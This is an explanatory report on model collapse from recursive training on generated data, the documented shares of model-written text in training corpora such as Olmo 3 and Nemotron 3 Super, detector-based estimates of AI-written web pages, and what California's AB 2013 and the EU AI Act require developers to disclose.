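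Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier version of the Wikipedia experiment, in which perplexity eventually settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, a real loss that still left the models far from useless.

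### Whether a small generated share does harm

An error can stay bounded and still be impossible to remove with more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this for linear regression on a mixture of real and generated data. With plenty of data, the squared error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples, σ² the noise in the data, p the generated share and c² the mismatch between generated and real data. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. A fit to the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the right answer to the generator's wrong one, and squaring that distance gives p²c².

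The paper concludes that a generated share of 1% can be enough to stop a model from improving with more data. Dohmatob and colleagues lowered this to 0.1% in the 2025 conference version. Both figures are correct for the formula, but they don't show that the harm would be noticeable. If c² equals σ², the two terms are the same size when n = d/p². That takes 100 examples per parameter with a 10% generated share, 10,000 with 1% and a million with 0.1%. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 170 tokens per parameter. The comparison is rough because a language model isn't a linear regression, but it suggests that a 1% share of reasonably good generated text would have little effect at that scale.

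Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories. When a moderate share of the stories was generated, the models improved more slowly with additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this.

In the one-generation mixing experiments, training on a mix with about 30% rephrased text lowered the loss on human writing. This result doesn't contradict the formula, which treats generated data as real data with errors added and leaves out the benefits of rephrasing. Those benefits could outweigh the errors for any amount of data a developer can afford, even if the errors would dominate with unlimited data.

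### How little human data prevents collapse

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* on May 14, 2026, finds that adding one outside data point in every round of training can prevent model collapse in exponential families, a class of simple statistical models. Live Science covered the study in 2026, reporting that adding a single human-made data point could prevent collapse.

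Suppose, for example, that in each round a model estimates a coin's chance of heads from 100 flips simulated with its previous estimate. If all 100 come up heads, the estimate becomes 100% and no later round can produce tails. Adding one flip of the real coin to each round keeps the estimate from staying at 100%, because a real tail eventually turns up and lowers it to 100/101.

The estimate can still be very poor. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, every estimate between 0% and 100% is equally likely in the long run under Jangjoo and colleagues' formula. With m real flips per round, the estimate is about as accurate as one from 2m + 1 real flips, no matter how many simulated flips are added. If the true chance of heads is only 1%, one real flip per round leaves the estimate below 0.1% about 89% of the time. Reducing the typical error to half a percentage point would take about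 200 real flips per round. One real data point per round therefore prevents permanent collapse but does little to preserve rare cases.

Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. They also show that a prior, meaning an assumption built into the model before it sees data, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data, but the model then reflects that assumption instead of the world.

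Turgeman and Tirer studied a loop closer to web crawling. All the old data remain, each new batch mixes real and generated samples, and the model can't distinguish them. They proved that, for normal distributions, the estimates eventually become exact as long as a fixed share of each new batch, however small, is real. But the amount of data needed rises steeply once more than half of each batch is generated.

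| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 95% | About 1,000 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

In one set of calculations, a million samples, a tenth of them real, gave only about the same accuracy as 100 real samples. Identifying the 100,000 real samples and discarding the rest would do about 1,000 times better, so labels that show which data are real can help more than additional data.

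The share of real data can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t is enough (about 14% at round 1,000), but 1/√t is not (about 3%).

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more demanding condition for guaranteeing stability. Its theory allows for persistent training errors and for temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. The ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability rises as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. At the standard temperature, if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, the condition requires more than 20,000 human examples for each generated one. This ratio is sufficient for stability, but a much lower one may be too. No developer could meet such a condition for every rare word in a language,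 so it is mainly useful for showing how strongly rare outcomes affect the ratio.

Experiments don't agree on the minimum share of human data needed to prevent collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models remained stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh, though they may have needed less. *ForTIFAI* tested language models of around a billion parameters, trained on a much smaller share of human text. At each of six stages, the newest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added one new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and finally about 15%. Collapse did not appear reliably in runs with fewer than six stages.

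ForTIFAI also changes how models learn. In September 2026, the news article *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported on the version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Models tend to give unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves, so the method ignores any token whose probability is already above a threshold such as 0.9 and concentrates training on less predictable text. With this method, models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much generated data before they collapsed. The method delays collapse, but it can't restore a fact that has disappeared from the data.

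### How real training differs

Commercial training looks much more like adding data than replacing them. Developers keep old web crawls, and the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Olmo 3's largely synthetic mid-training came after a much longer pretraining on mostly human data. Rephrasing human text also brings fresh human content into each round, which the researcher with her 100 heights did not have.

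Realistic training setups also include filters and verifiers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites studies in which checking or correcting generated data prevents collapse, but also one in which selecting biased data speeds up collapse. A filter can only choose from what a model writes. For example, if a model has stopped using a certain method of proof, Lean can verify its other proofs but can't detect that the method is missing.

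Web crawls contain unlabelled AI text, so it is realistic to assume that real and generated data arrive mixed together. It is not yet realistic to assume that a loop runs for 100 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that normal practice can avoid the catastrophic scenarios, but that losing rare cases is a real risk. That seems right, although no one has run such a loop with a frontier model.

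The height curve settles on a height that a real person could easily have. A collapsing language model might similarly keep writing like a person while representing fewer and fewer kinds of people. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often concern marginalized groups, who would probably be among the first to disappear from its output.

Developers first need to keep the original human archive, even if it becomes a small percentage of the total. If new data aren't labeled as human or generated, Turgeman and Tirer's results support keeping at least half of each new batch human, though that share could be lower with a reliable way to remove generated text. Neither measure gives a minimum human share that applies in every case, because the number of human examples of rare subjects matters more than the percentage.

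A subject that appears on one page in a million would be on about 9,700 of the 9.7 billion pages left after Olmo 3's initial cleaning. If the developers kept a random 1% of those pages and had a model write the rest from memory, only about 97 human-written pages on the subject would remain. They could keep more by deliberately choosing pages on rare subjects, but they would first have to recognize them, and a quality filter trained on typical good writing may well reject them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes testing a data mixture in advance by measuring how well one generation covers a chosen group of rare cases, then using the result to forecast the chance that later generations will lose them.

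## Documented shares in published models

Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super are both capable open models with unusually good documentation, but the share of their training data written by models differs widely. Models wrote about 2% of the tokens that Olmo 3 trained on before post-training, compared with roughly half for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in March 2026.

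The table puts these two next to other documented models and corpora. Dates are those of the reports.

| Model or corpus | Date | Stage | Total tokens | Generated tokens | Generated share | What counts as generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2023 | Pretraining | 30 billion | 24–30 billion | 80–100% | Textbook-style text |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | Pretraining | About 10 trillion | About 4 trillion | About 40% | Newly written text, not rewritten web pages |
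| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | Pretraining corpus | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 30% | Rephrased web pages |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Pretraining | About 36 trillion | "Trillions" | At least 6% | Not broken down |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Supervised examples | 4.3 billion | Nearly all | Nearly 100% | Reasoning traces and answers |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | All stages before post-training | 5.8 trillion | About 0.14 trillion | About 2% | Model-written mid-training text |
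| SYNTH | 2026 | Pretraining corpus | Almost 80 billion | Almost 80 billion | About 100% | Everything, mostly based on Wikipedia |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Pretraining | 25 trillion | 12–19 trillion | 48–76% | Rephrased pages, worked answers and some code |

Vintage Data describes Phi-1.5's training data as wholly synthetic, but Microsoft also reused about 6 billion tokens of filtered human code from Phi-1, so the synthetic share is probably closer to 80%. The 40% synthetic share given for Phi-4 is too low under the strict rule, which also counts the rewritten web pages that made up another 15% of its training.

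"Trillions" is much less precise than a percentage. For Qwen3, it could mean 2 trillion tokens or 10 trillion, which would be 6% or 28% of the training data. Kimi K2's developers rephrased each large knowledge collection at most twice. If they kept the originals and the rephrased versions were about as long, models wrote up to two thirds of the unique text in those collections, but that doesn't give a share for the whole corpus.

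The pretraining shares near 100% belong to small models, so they aren't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

### How NVIDIA's generated share grew

NVIDIA's web corpus is the best-documented case of a developer increasing the share of model-generated text. Filtering for popular web corpora had removed 90% of the original text, which left too little for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) addressed this shortage by rephrasing text with a language model, combining several quality classifiers, and relying less on simple filtering rules.

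The second version of the corpus came out in August 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, two models generated 2,508 billion of its tokens, or 43%, and the other 3,360 billion were made without a language model. The generated part includes 558 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote in English and then translated into 15 languages.

Before *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA had rephrased only its highest-quality web pages. For that model it also rephrased the next tier down, using five different prompts on pages from 110 web crawls. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens and brought the model-generated share of the web corpus to about half.

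### Adding up Nemotron 3 Super

The estimated share for Nemotron 3 Super differs greatly depending on whether one adds up the datasets on its model card or uses the percentages in its technical report.

The NVIDIA (2026) model card lists 153 datasets totaling 15.57 trillion tokens and has a separate table of synthetic datasets. The sizes stated in that table add up to 1.57 trillion tokens, or 10% of the total. This is far too low an estimate of the synthetic share, because most rows have no size. The largest row for rephrased web pages also covers only 416 billion tokens, whereas the August 2025 release attributes about 2,500 billion to the same two models.

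About 561 billion of the list's 1,570 billion tokens are web pages about code and mathematics that Microsoft's Phi-4 model cleaned up. For the code pages, Phi-4 was meant to remove menus and other clutter while leaving the code and equations intact. This is like correcting a scanned book, so most of the result counts as human-written under the strict rule.

The company's other documents fill some of the gaps:

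- 2,508 billion tokens of rephrased and translated web text from the 2025 release
- 2,100 billion tokens from the second tier of pages
- 336 billion tokens of questions with worked answers
- 175 billion tokens of synthetic code data
- 73 billion tokens of rewritten mathematics pages

That makes 5.2 trillion tokens, or a third of the listed total, assuming that the 15.57 trillion includes all of these collections in full.

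NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* gives the data mixture for each of two training phases. The model trained on 25 trillion tokens and saw some of the data more than once. The table groups the 16 categories into four.

| Kind of text | First 20 trillion tokens | Last 5 trillion tokens | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | 33.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Questions with worked answers | 14.6% | 15.8% | 14.8% |
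| Code, mathematics, other languages and Wikipedia | 28.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary web pages, PDFs and academic text | 23.6% | 27.5% | 24.4% |

NVIDIA labels the first two groups synthetic, and together they make up 47.5% of the tokens. If models had also written everything in the third group, the synthetic share would be 75.6%. The true share is probably between these figures, since the third group clearly mixes human and generated text.

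A better estimate assumes that the model saw the datasets within each category in proportion to their size:

1. **Code (14% of training).** The company's code collections hold 1,090 billion tokens. At least 175 billion of them are synthetic, and at most the 343 billion that did not come from the main GitHub crawl. This adds between 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points.
2. **Mathematics (6.4%).** Phi-4 rewrote 73 billion of the 206 billion tokens and only cleaned the rest. This adds 2.3 points.
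3. **Other languages (5%).** If the category consists of 813 billion tokens of crawled pages and the 558 billion tokens of translated questions and answers, it adds 2 points.
4. **Wikipedia (0.6%).** A Qwen model revised the English articles for clarity, so this adds somewhere between nothing and 0.6 points.

Code cleaned from web pages, the remaining 2.1%, adds nothing under the strict rule. The total comes to between 54% and 57%.

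| Method | Generated tokens | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated sizes on the model card | 1.6 trillion | 15.6 trillion listed | 10% |
| Sizes from the other documents | 5.2 trillion | 15.6 trillion listed | 33% |
| Mixture, categories labelled synthetic | 11.9 trillion | 25 trillion trained on | 48% |
| Mixture, with estimates for mixed categories | 13.5–14.2 trillion | 25 trillion trained on | 54–57% |
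| Mixture, all mixed categories | 18.9 trillion | 25 trillion trained on | 76% |

The synthetic share could be lower than even the 48% estimate, because one of the five rephrasing formats copies a human-written passage from the original page and adds short questions and answers after it. If a third of the rephrased text is in this format and half of each such document is the copied passage, every estimate based on the mixture falls by about 5 points. AI-written pages in the ordinary web crawl would raise the estimates. "About half" therefore seems a fair summary, but the estimates aren't precise to the nearest percentage point.

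An outsider would find it hard to do much better. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to reproducing the pretraining, estimates that the company's released datasets cover 8 to 10 trillion tokens of the mixture. Code is the largest missing category and also the one whose authorship is most uncertain.

Model-generated text makes up a third of the listed tokens but half of the tokens trained on because some of it was repeated. NVIDIA gives more weight to data it considers better, including rephrased versions of its best pages. These rephrased versions supplied 5.6 trillion training tokens, while the same tier of pages in their original wording supplied 1.6 trillion. The 2025 release has about 2 trillion English tokens of this rephrased text, so the model may have seen much of it nearly three times. Olmo 3's developers instead repeated the human originals of their best pages.

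Models had rephrased about 70% of the crawled English web text used to train Nemotron 3 Super. That is well above the roughly 30% that worked best for Kang and colleagues, and for Roberts and colleagues when human text was plentiful, but almost the same as the 71% that Roberts and colleagues found when it was scarce. The match may be a coincidence, but good web text probably is scarce for a developer with strict quality filters and 25 trillion tokens to fill.

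Under the loose rule, up to 85% of the training would be human. Only the questions with worked answers would clearly fall outside.

NVIDIA's label also covers very different kinds of text. For one dataset, the company took 91 programming concepts from the HumanEval programming test and had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write problems and solutions that used them. It kept about 15 million pairs after checking that each was valid Python. This check catches syntax errors but not wrong answers, so the data are still generator-grounded. NVIDIA also reports the finished model's HumanEval score, which may be slightly inflated because the training problems used concepts from that test.

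Two later models use much of the same data. On the card for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) lists 226 datasets totaling 14.8 trillion tokens and says the model trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The additions include 35 billion tokens that a Qwen model generated from Wikipedia and 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for which NVIDIA (2026) published a card in August, trained on more than 20 trillion tokens from largely the same collections. Their generated shares could be close to Nemotron 3 Super's, but dataset sizes alone aren't enough to tell, as the jump from 10% to 48% shows.

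### After pretraining

Developers differ much less in post-training. Models wrote nearly all of the answers in the supervised examples for Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron models.

In some of this data, models write the human side as well. To teach Nemotron 3 Nano to use tools in conversation, NVIDIA had language models play a user with a task, the assistant, and the software the assistant called. Another model then removed conversations in which any of the three acted against its goals. For general chat, NVIDIA started with real users' messages but had a model write the user's later messages. Counting every "user" message as human-written would therefore overstate the human share of both datasets.

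### What the closed developers have said

Nobody outside the companies can repeat the Nemotron calculation for Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok. Their developers have made some voluntary statements about generated data, but these are mostly descriptions or hints and not numbers. (Legally required summaries are a separate source.)

Meta has been the most specific of the five. It said Llama 3's training data contained 15 trillion tokens, but this figure combines human and generated text. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it said models had generated the vast majority of the supervised examples.

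Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists data the company generated internally as one of several sources, without giving an amount. Kutasov and colleagues give a number, but only for one experiment.

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes training smaller models on a larger model's predictions. The text can still be human-written, since the smaller model learns the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each next token. Counting only who wrote the text would therefore miss the larger model's influence.

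OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This only hints at model-generated training data, because "generate" could refer to people typing. The company's experiment with generated documents about AI gives a number, but for a research model, not a product.

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct its errors and then train on the result. Taken literally, this would be rephrasing on a larger scale than NVIDIA's, but the announcement doesn't show what xAI did afterward.

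### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

Open models may be a useful guide to closed ones because closed developers also want more good text than the web supplies and know about the same methods. Their budgets are also larger, so rephrasing should take up a smaller share of them.

On the other hand, closed developers have human data that most open developers lack, including licensed archives, paid experts' work and their own users' conversations, so they may have less reason to rewrite the web three or four times. An open developer may also have a legal reason to rephrase. In the terms for its 2025 release, NVIDIA stresses that copyright doesn't protect facts, and facts are what a rephrased page keeps. But this can't be the main reason, since the same release includes more than 3 trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

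Distillation makes it harder to compare open models with frontier ones. Many open models were trained partly on text from closed models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on questions generated by GPT-4o mini. A frontier company has no stronger outside model to copy, so more of its generated text must come from its own earlier models and from reinforcement learning. An open model and a frontier model could therefore have the same percentage of generated text in their training data even though the text itself is quite different.

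Nearly all the models listed on Nemotron 3 Super's model card as generating its training data have downloadable weights. These open-weight models come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. The card lists the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only once, for writing the prompts in a set of search tasks. However, models with downloadable weights may themselves have been trained on the output of closed models. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for gpt-oss, so its closed models may have contributed to Nemotron indirectly.

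Open models are probably a good guide to the supervised post-training data of closed models, because developers with quite different pretraining data all ended up using model-written answers. They are a poor guide to pretraining data, because the model-generated share differs by a factor of more than 20 between Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and a closed model could plausibly be near either of them.

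## How much of the open web is now written by AI

Olmo 3's developers know that models wrote about 140 billion of the tokens it trained on before post-training, because they chose those datasets themselves. They don't know how much of the roughly 4.2 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages was also written by AI. If 5% was, that would add about 210 billion tokens, more than the team knowingly included. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on finding AI-written text in training data, advises developers to assume that any large crawl contains an unknown amount of it. So even a developer with complete records of its sources may not know what share of its data humans wrote.

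### How researchers detect AI text

Some detectors are classifiers trained on pairs of texts, one by a person and one that a model wrote or edited. Pangram sells such a detector and has released a weaker open version, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Binoculars, another open detector, needs no such examples. It uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, because models tend to write more predictably than people. As a result, it can mistake famous human texts for AI writing. In *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of websites with mostly machine-written text, a method based on Binoculars flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which language models have largely memorized.

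Detectors also go out of date. In 2025 the same method recognized nearly all the test sites the researchers made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in 2026, the method recognized none of 67 new sites. It also missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test, but DeGenTWeb estimates that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

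Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a large collection from its word frequencies, without classifying individual documents. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words of scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024. Suppose people use a word once per million words and models use it 41 times per million. If it appears 9 times per million in new abstracts, models wrote about (9 − 1) / (41 − 1) = 20% of the text. The estimate will be too high if people pick up the word from chatbots, and too low if newer models stop overusing it, as GPT-4o did with "boasts".

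A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key will pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time, so the chance that 130 or more of a passage's 200 tokens would come from that half is less than 1 in 50,000. But only someone with the key can run the test, paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark. None of the estimates below relies on watermarks.

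### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human texts and misses some AI texts. If the true AI share is s, the flagged share is s × detection rate + (1 − s) × false-positive rate. Solving for s gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a detector correctly flags 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. If it flags 20% of all pages, the true AI share is (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 24%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 240. The detector flags 192 of those and about 8 of the 760 human-written pages, for a total of about 200.

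The correction works for a collection of pages but not for a single page. DeGenTWeb points out that if 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector caught every machine-written one, a 1% false-positive rate would still mean that about a sixth of the sites it flagged were human-written.

The error rates also have to match the kind of page being measured. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the open Pangram detector to flag 1% of human-written English test documents. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused many of them. Using a false-positive rate of 4.5% lowers the answer in the example from 24% to 21%.

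The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-written. In tests, the open detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts in one collection, but only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages. The non-English texts came from 2023-era models.

### New pages and all pages

Visokay and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, sampled from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the last crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

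The AI-written share is higher among new pages than in a whole crawl, which also contains pages that are many years old. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only pages tagged as articles, which may favour commercial sites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the month when the Internet Archive first saved them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, gives one figure for all English pages and another for those dated after ChatGPT's release.

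Other researchers have studied particular kinds of text. Jenna Russell and colleagues audited American newspapers and found that most of the AI use was in small local ones. Weixin Liang and colleagues applied word-frequency methods to peer reviews and scientific papers. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code.

| Kind of text | Study | Sample and date | Detector or method | AI share |
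|---|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles | Graphite | 55,400 articles from 2020 on; figure for early 2026 | Three commercial detectors | 50% |
| New English pages | Dolezal and colleagues | 33 monthly samples, to May 2025 | Commercial Pangram | About 35% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Bestvater and colleagues | Part of a 10,000-page sample, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| All English pages | Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
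| All pages with enough text | Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 2019 on; figure for August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
| Newspaper articles | Russell and colleagues | 186,000 articles, summer 2025 | Commercial Pangram | 9% |
| Peer reviews at AI conferences | Liang and colleagues | Reviews from 2023 and 2024 | Word frequencies | 6.5–17% |
| Computer science abstracts | Liang and colleagues | Papers to September 2024 | Word frequencies | About 22% |
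| Python functions by American programmers | Daniotti and colleagues | GitHub, end of 2024 | Trained classifier | About 30% |

The figures for reviews, abstracts and code are two years old or more, and the current ones are probably higher.

The Pew team's figure of 10% is surprisingly far from the 33% that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages, since both teams used the same archive and open detector. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. If the same share of the Pew sample was that short and the detector flagged none of those pages, the 10% would become about 17% of the remaining pages. Correcting for a detection rate of 72% raises that to about 22%. The Pew team also used a stricter cut-off, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it probably missed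 more AI text than the 72% rate implies. A fair estimate seems to be that AI wrote a fifth to a third of English pages with a reasonable amount of text.

Pew's figure for recent pages is also less certain than its match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% suggests, because only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical.

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stayed near 50% for five quarters. But in the corrected estimates for all pages, the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and 8.1 points a year afterwards. If half of new pages were AI-written and nothing else changed, that share should rise more and more slowly as it approached 50%. One explanation is that AI sites publish more. DeGenTWeb found that among established sites in Bing's search results, those that had switched to machine-written text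 typically had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, while the number fell for other sites. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, or articles may not be typical of the web.

### What people read and what developers keep

People probably encounter less AI text than its share of all pages suggests. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The estimated share of pages with AI text was about 6% for .gov and .edu and 29.5% for .com.

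Links are only a rough guide to readership, and the evidence from search results is mixed. Graphite says that AI articles largely don't appear in Google. DeGenTWeb found that 44% of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than others. Common Crawl also misses most social media, where people do much of their reading.

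For training, the share that matters is the AI-written share of the tokens left after a developer filters the data. Counting tokens instead of pages probably raises the AI share, because 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text, about twice the rate for shorter pages. If long, medium and short pages averaged 800, 200 and 100 words, pages with AI text would hold about 28% of all the words, though not all of those words would be AI-written.

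Filters remove most obvious nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. The filters for Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 15-trillion-token web corpus, let through about 3% of these pages. One such page is in the released corpus, and the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

Some filters may favour AI text when it is fluent. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), a popular quality filter preferred pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia to the originals in all 26 subject areas. Two other filters were trained partly on model-written examples of good text, according to *Gaperon* (2025) and *GneissWeb* (2025). DeGenTWeb examined only pages that passed a filter designed for training data, and still classified 20.9% of the sites first archived in early 2026 as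 mostly machine-written. None of these studies measured the AI share of a corpus before and after filtering, so it isn't clear whether filters raise or lower it overall.

### Text that AI only edited

All these estimates depend on how they treat mixed authorship. The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised. Most of those pages would still count as largely human under the strict rule. Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote or assisted with most of it, and DeGenTWeb deliberately excludes sites where a model only polished human writing.

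Detectors' results differ most on text that people and models wrote together. On 258 such texts in English, the open Pangram detector flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens. Binoculars missed more than half of the documents in which a model had written over three quarters of the tokens.

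Detectors could miss a lot of AI text in the opposite case, where a person lightly edits an AI draft. Graphite reports that its detectors miss less than 2% of AI articles on average, but it didn't test them on edited drafts. If people had edited half of the AI pages in the worked example and the detector caught only 40% of those, its average detection rate would be 60%. If it still flagged 20% of pages, the true AI share would be 32% instead of 24%. Nobody knows how common such editing is, so the published margins of error, often about one percentage point, greatly understate the uncertainty about how much of the text AI wrote.

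### Finding text that people wrote

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use crawls from before late 2022. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged two as AI-written. These crawls still contain some older machine text, especially machine translations in less widely used languages. They also can't grow, and they contain nothing about later events, software or slang.

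A page has to be dated by when it was captured, because publishers can put any date on it. An old web address doesn't show that the current text is old either. Of the mostly machine-written sites in the DeGenTWeb team's Bing results, 68% had an archived page from before 2023. One belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and now hosts generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

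For newer text, Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic records of human origin, similar to C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited. A signature can show who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but a person can still sign a chatbot's answer. Most human writing has no such record, so a developer that accepted only signed text would discard nearly all of it.

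Licensed archives come from known publishers, who can promise that people wrote the text. The licence covers only the right to use the text, however, and the newspaper audit suggests that recent articles need checking too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text. It is large for an archive of human writing but leaves out most modern journalism and fiction.

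Scanned books from before 2022 are almost entirely human-written and include much text that never appeared on the web. In the United States, though, many books published since 1931 are still under copyright, so a developer may need permission to use them. Books also contain little of the informal writing found on forums, where people ask for help, argue and correct each other.

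## What disclosure laws reveal

Outsiders can estimate how much of the text on the web is AI-generated, but only developers know how much training text they generated with models. Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither requires them to disclose what share of it models generated. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

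### The wording of the two laws

AB 2013 lists 12 topics for each summary. The last is whether the system used "synthetic data generation" in its development, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law defines this as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Explaining what the synthetic data were for is optional.

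This definition best fits an older kind of synthetic data. A hospital might use 10,000 real patient records as seed data to generate 10,000 invented ones with the same mix of ages and illnesses. A rephrased web page also fits, but a textbook chapter written from a topic title fits poorly because it has little in common statistically with the title. One could count all of the generator's training data as the seed data, but then the definition would cover anything a language model writes.

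The EU law works through a standard form, published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data and has four main fields:

- whether the developer, or someone working for it, created AI-generated data to train the model
- whether the data are text, images, audio or video
- which general-purpose models on the market generated them, with links to those models' own summaries
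- information about any other models that generated data, including the developer's unreleased ones

The section applies to training directly on the output of "another AI model". The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The section excludes data that AI only cleaned or enriched, such as images that a model captioned. Under point 22 of the notice, developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive.

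### How a rephrased web corpus might be classified

A developer that made the partly rephrased corpus Nemotron-CC, as NVIDIA did, should answer "yes" in section 2.5 and name the model that rephrased the text. A developer that downloaded Nemotron-CC would report it under public datasets and could answer "no" in section 2.5, even though it trained on the same text.

An outsider could learn more from the second answer. The form requires developers to name and link to any large public dataset they used, so a reader could look up Nemotron-CC and find that 30% of it was generated, while the first developer would not have to give any amount.

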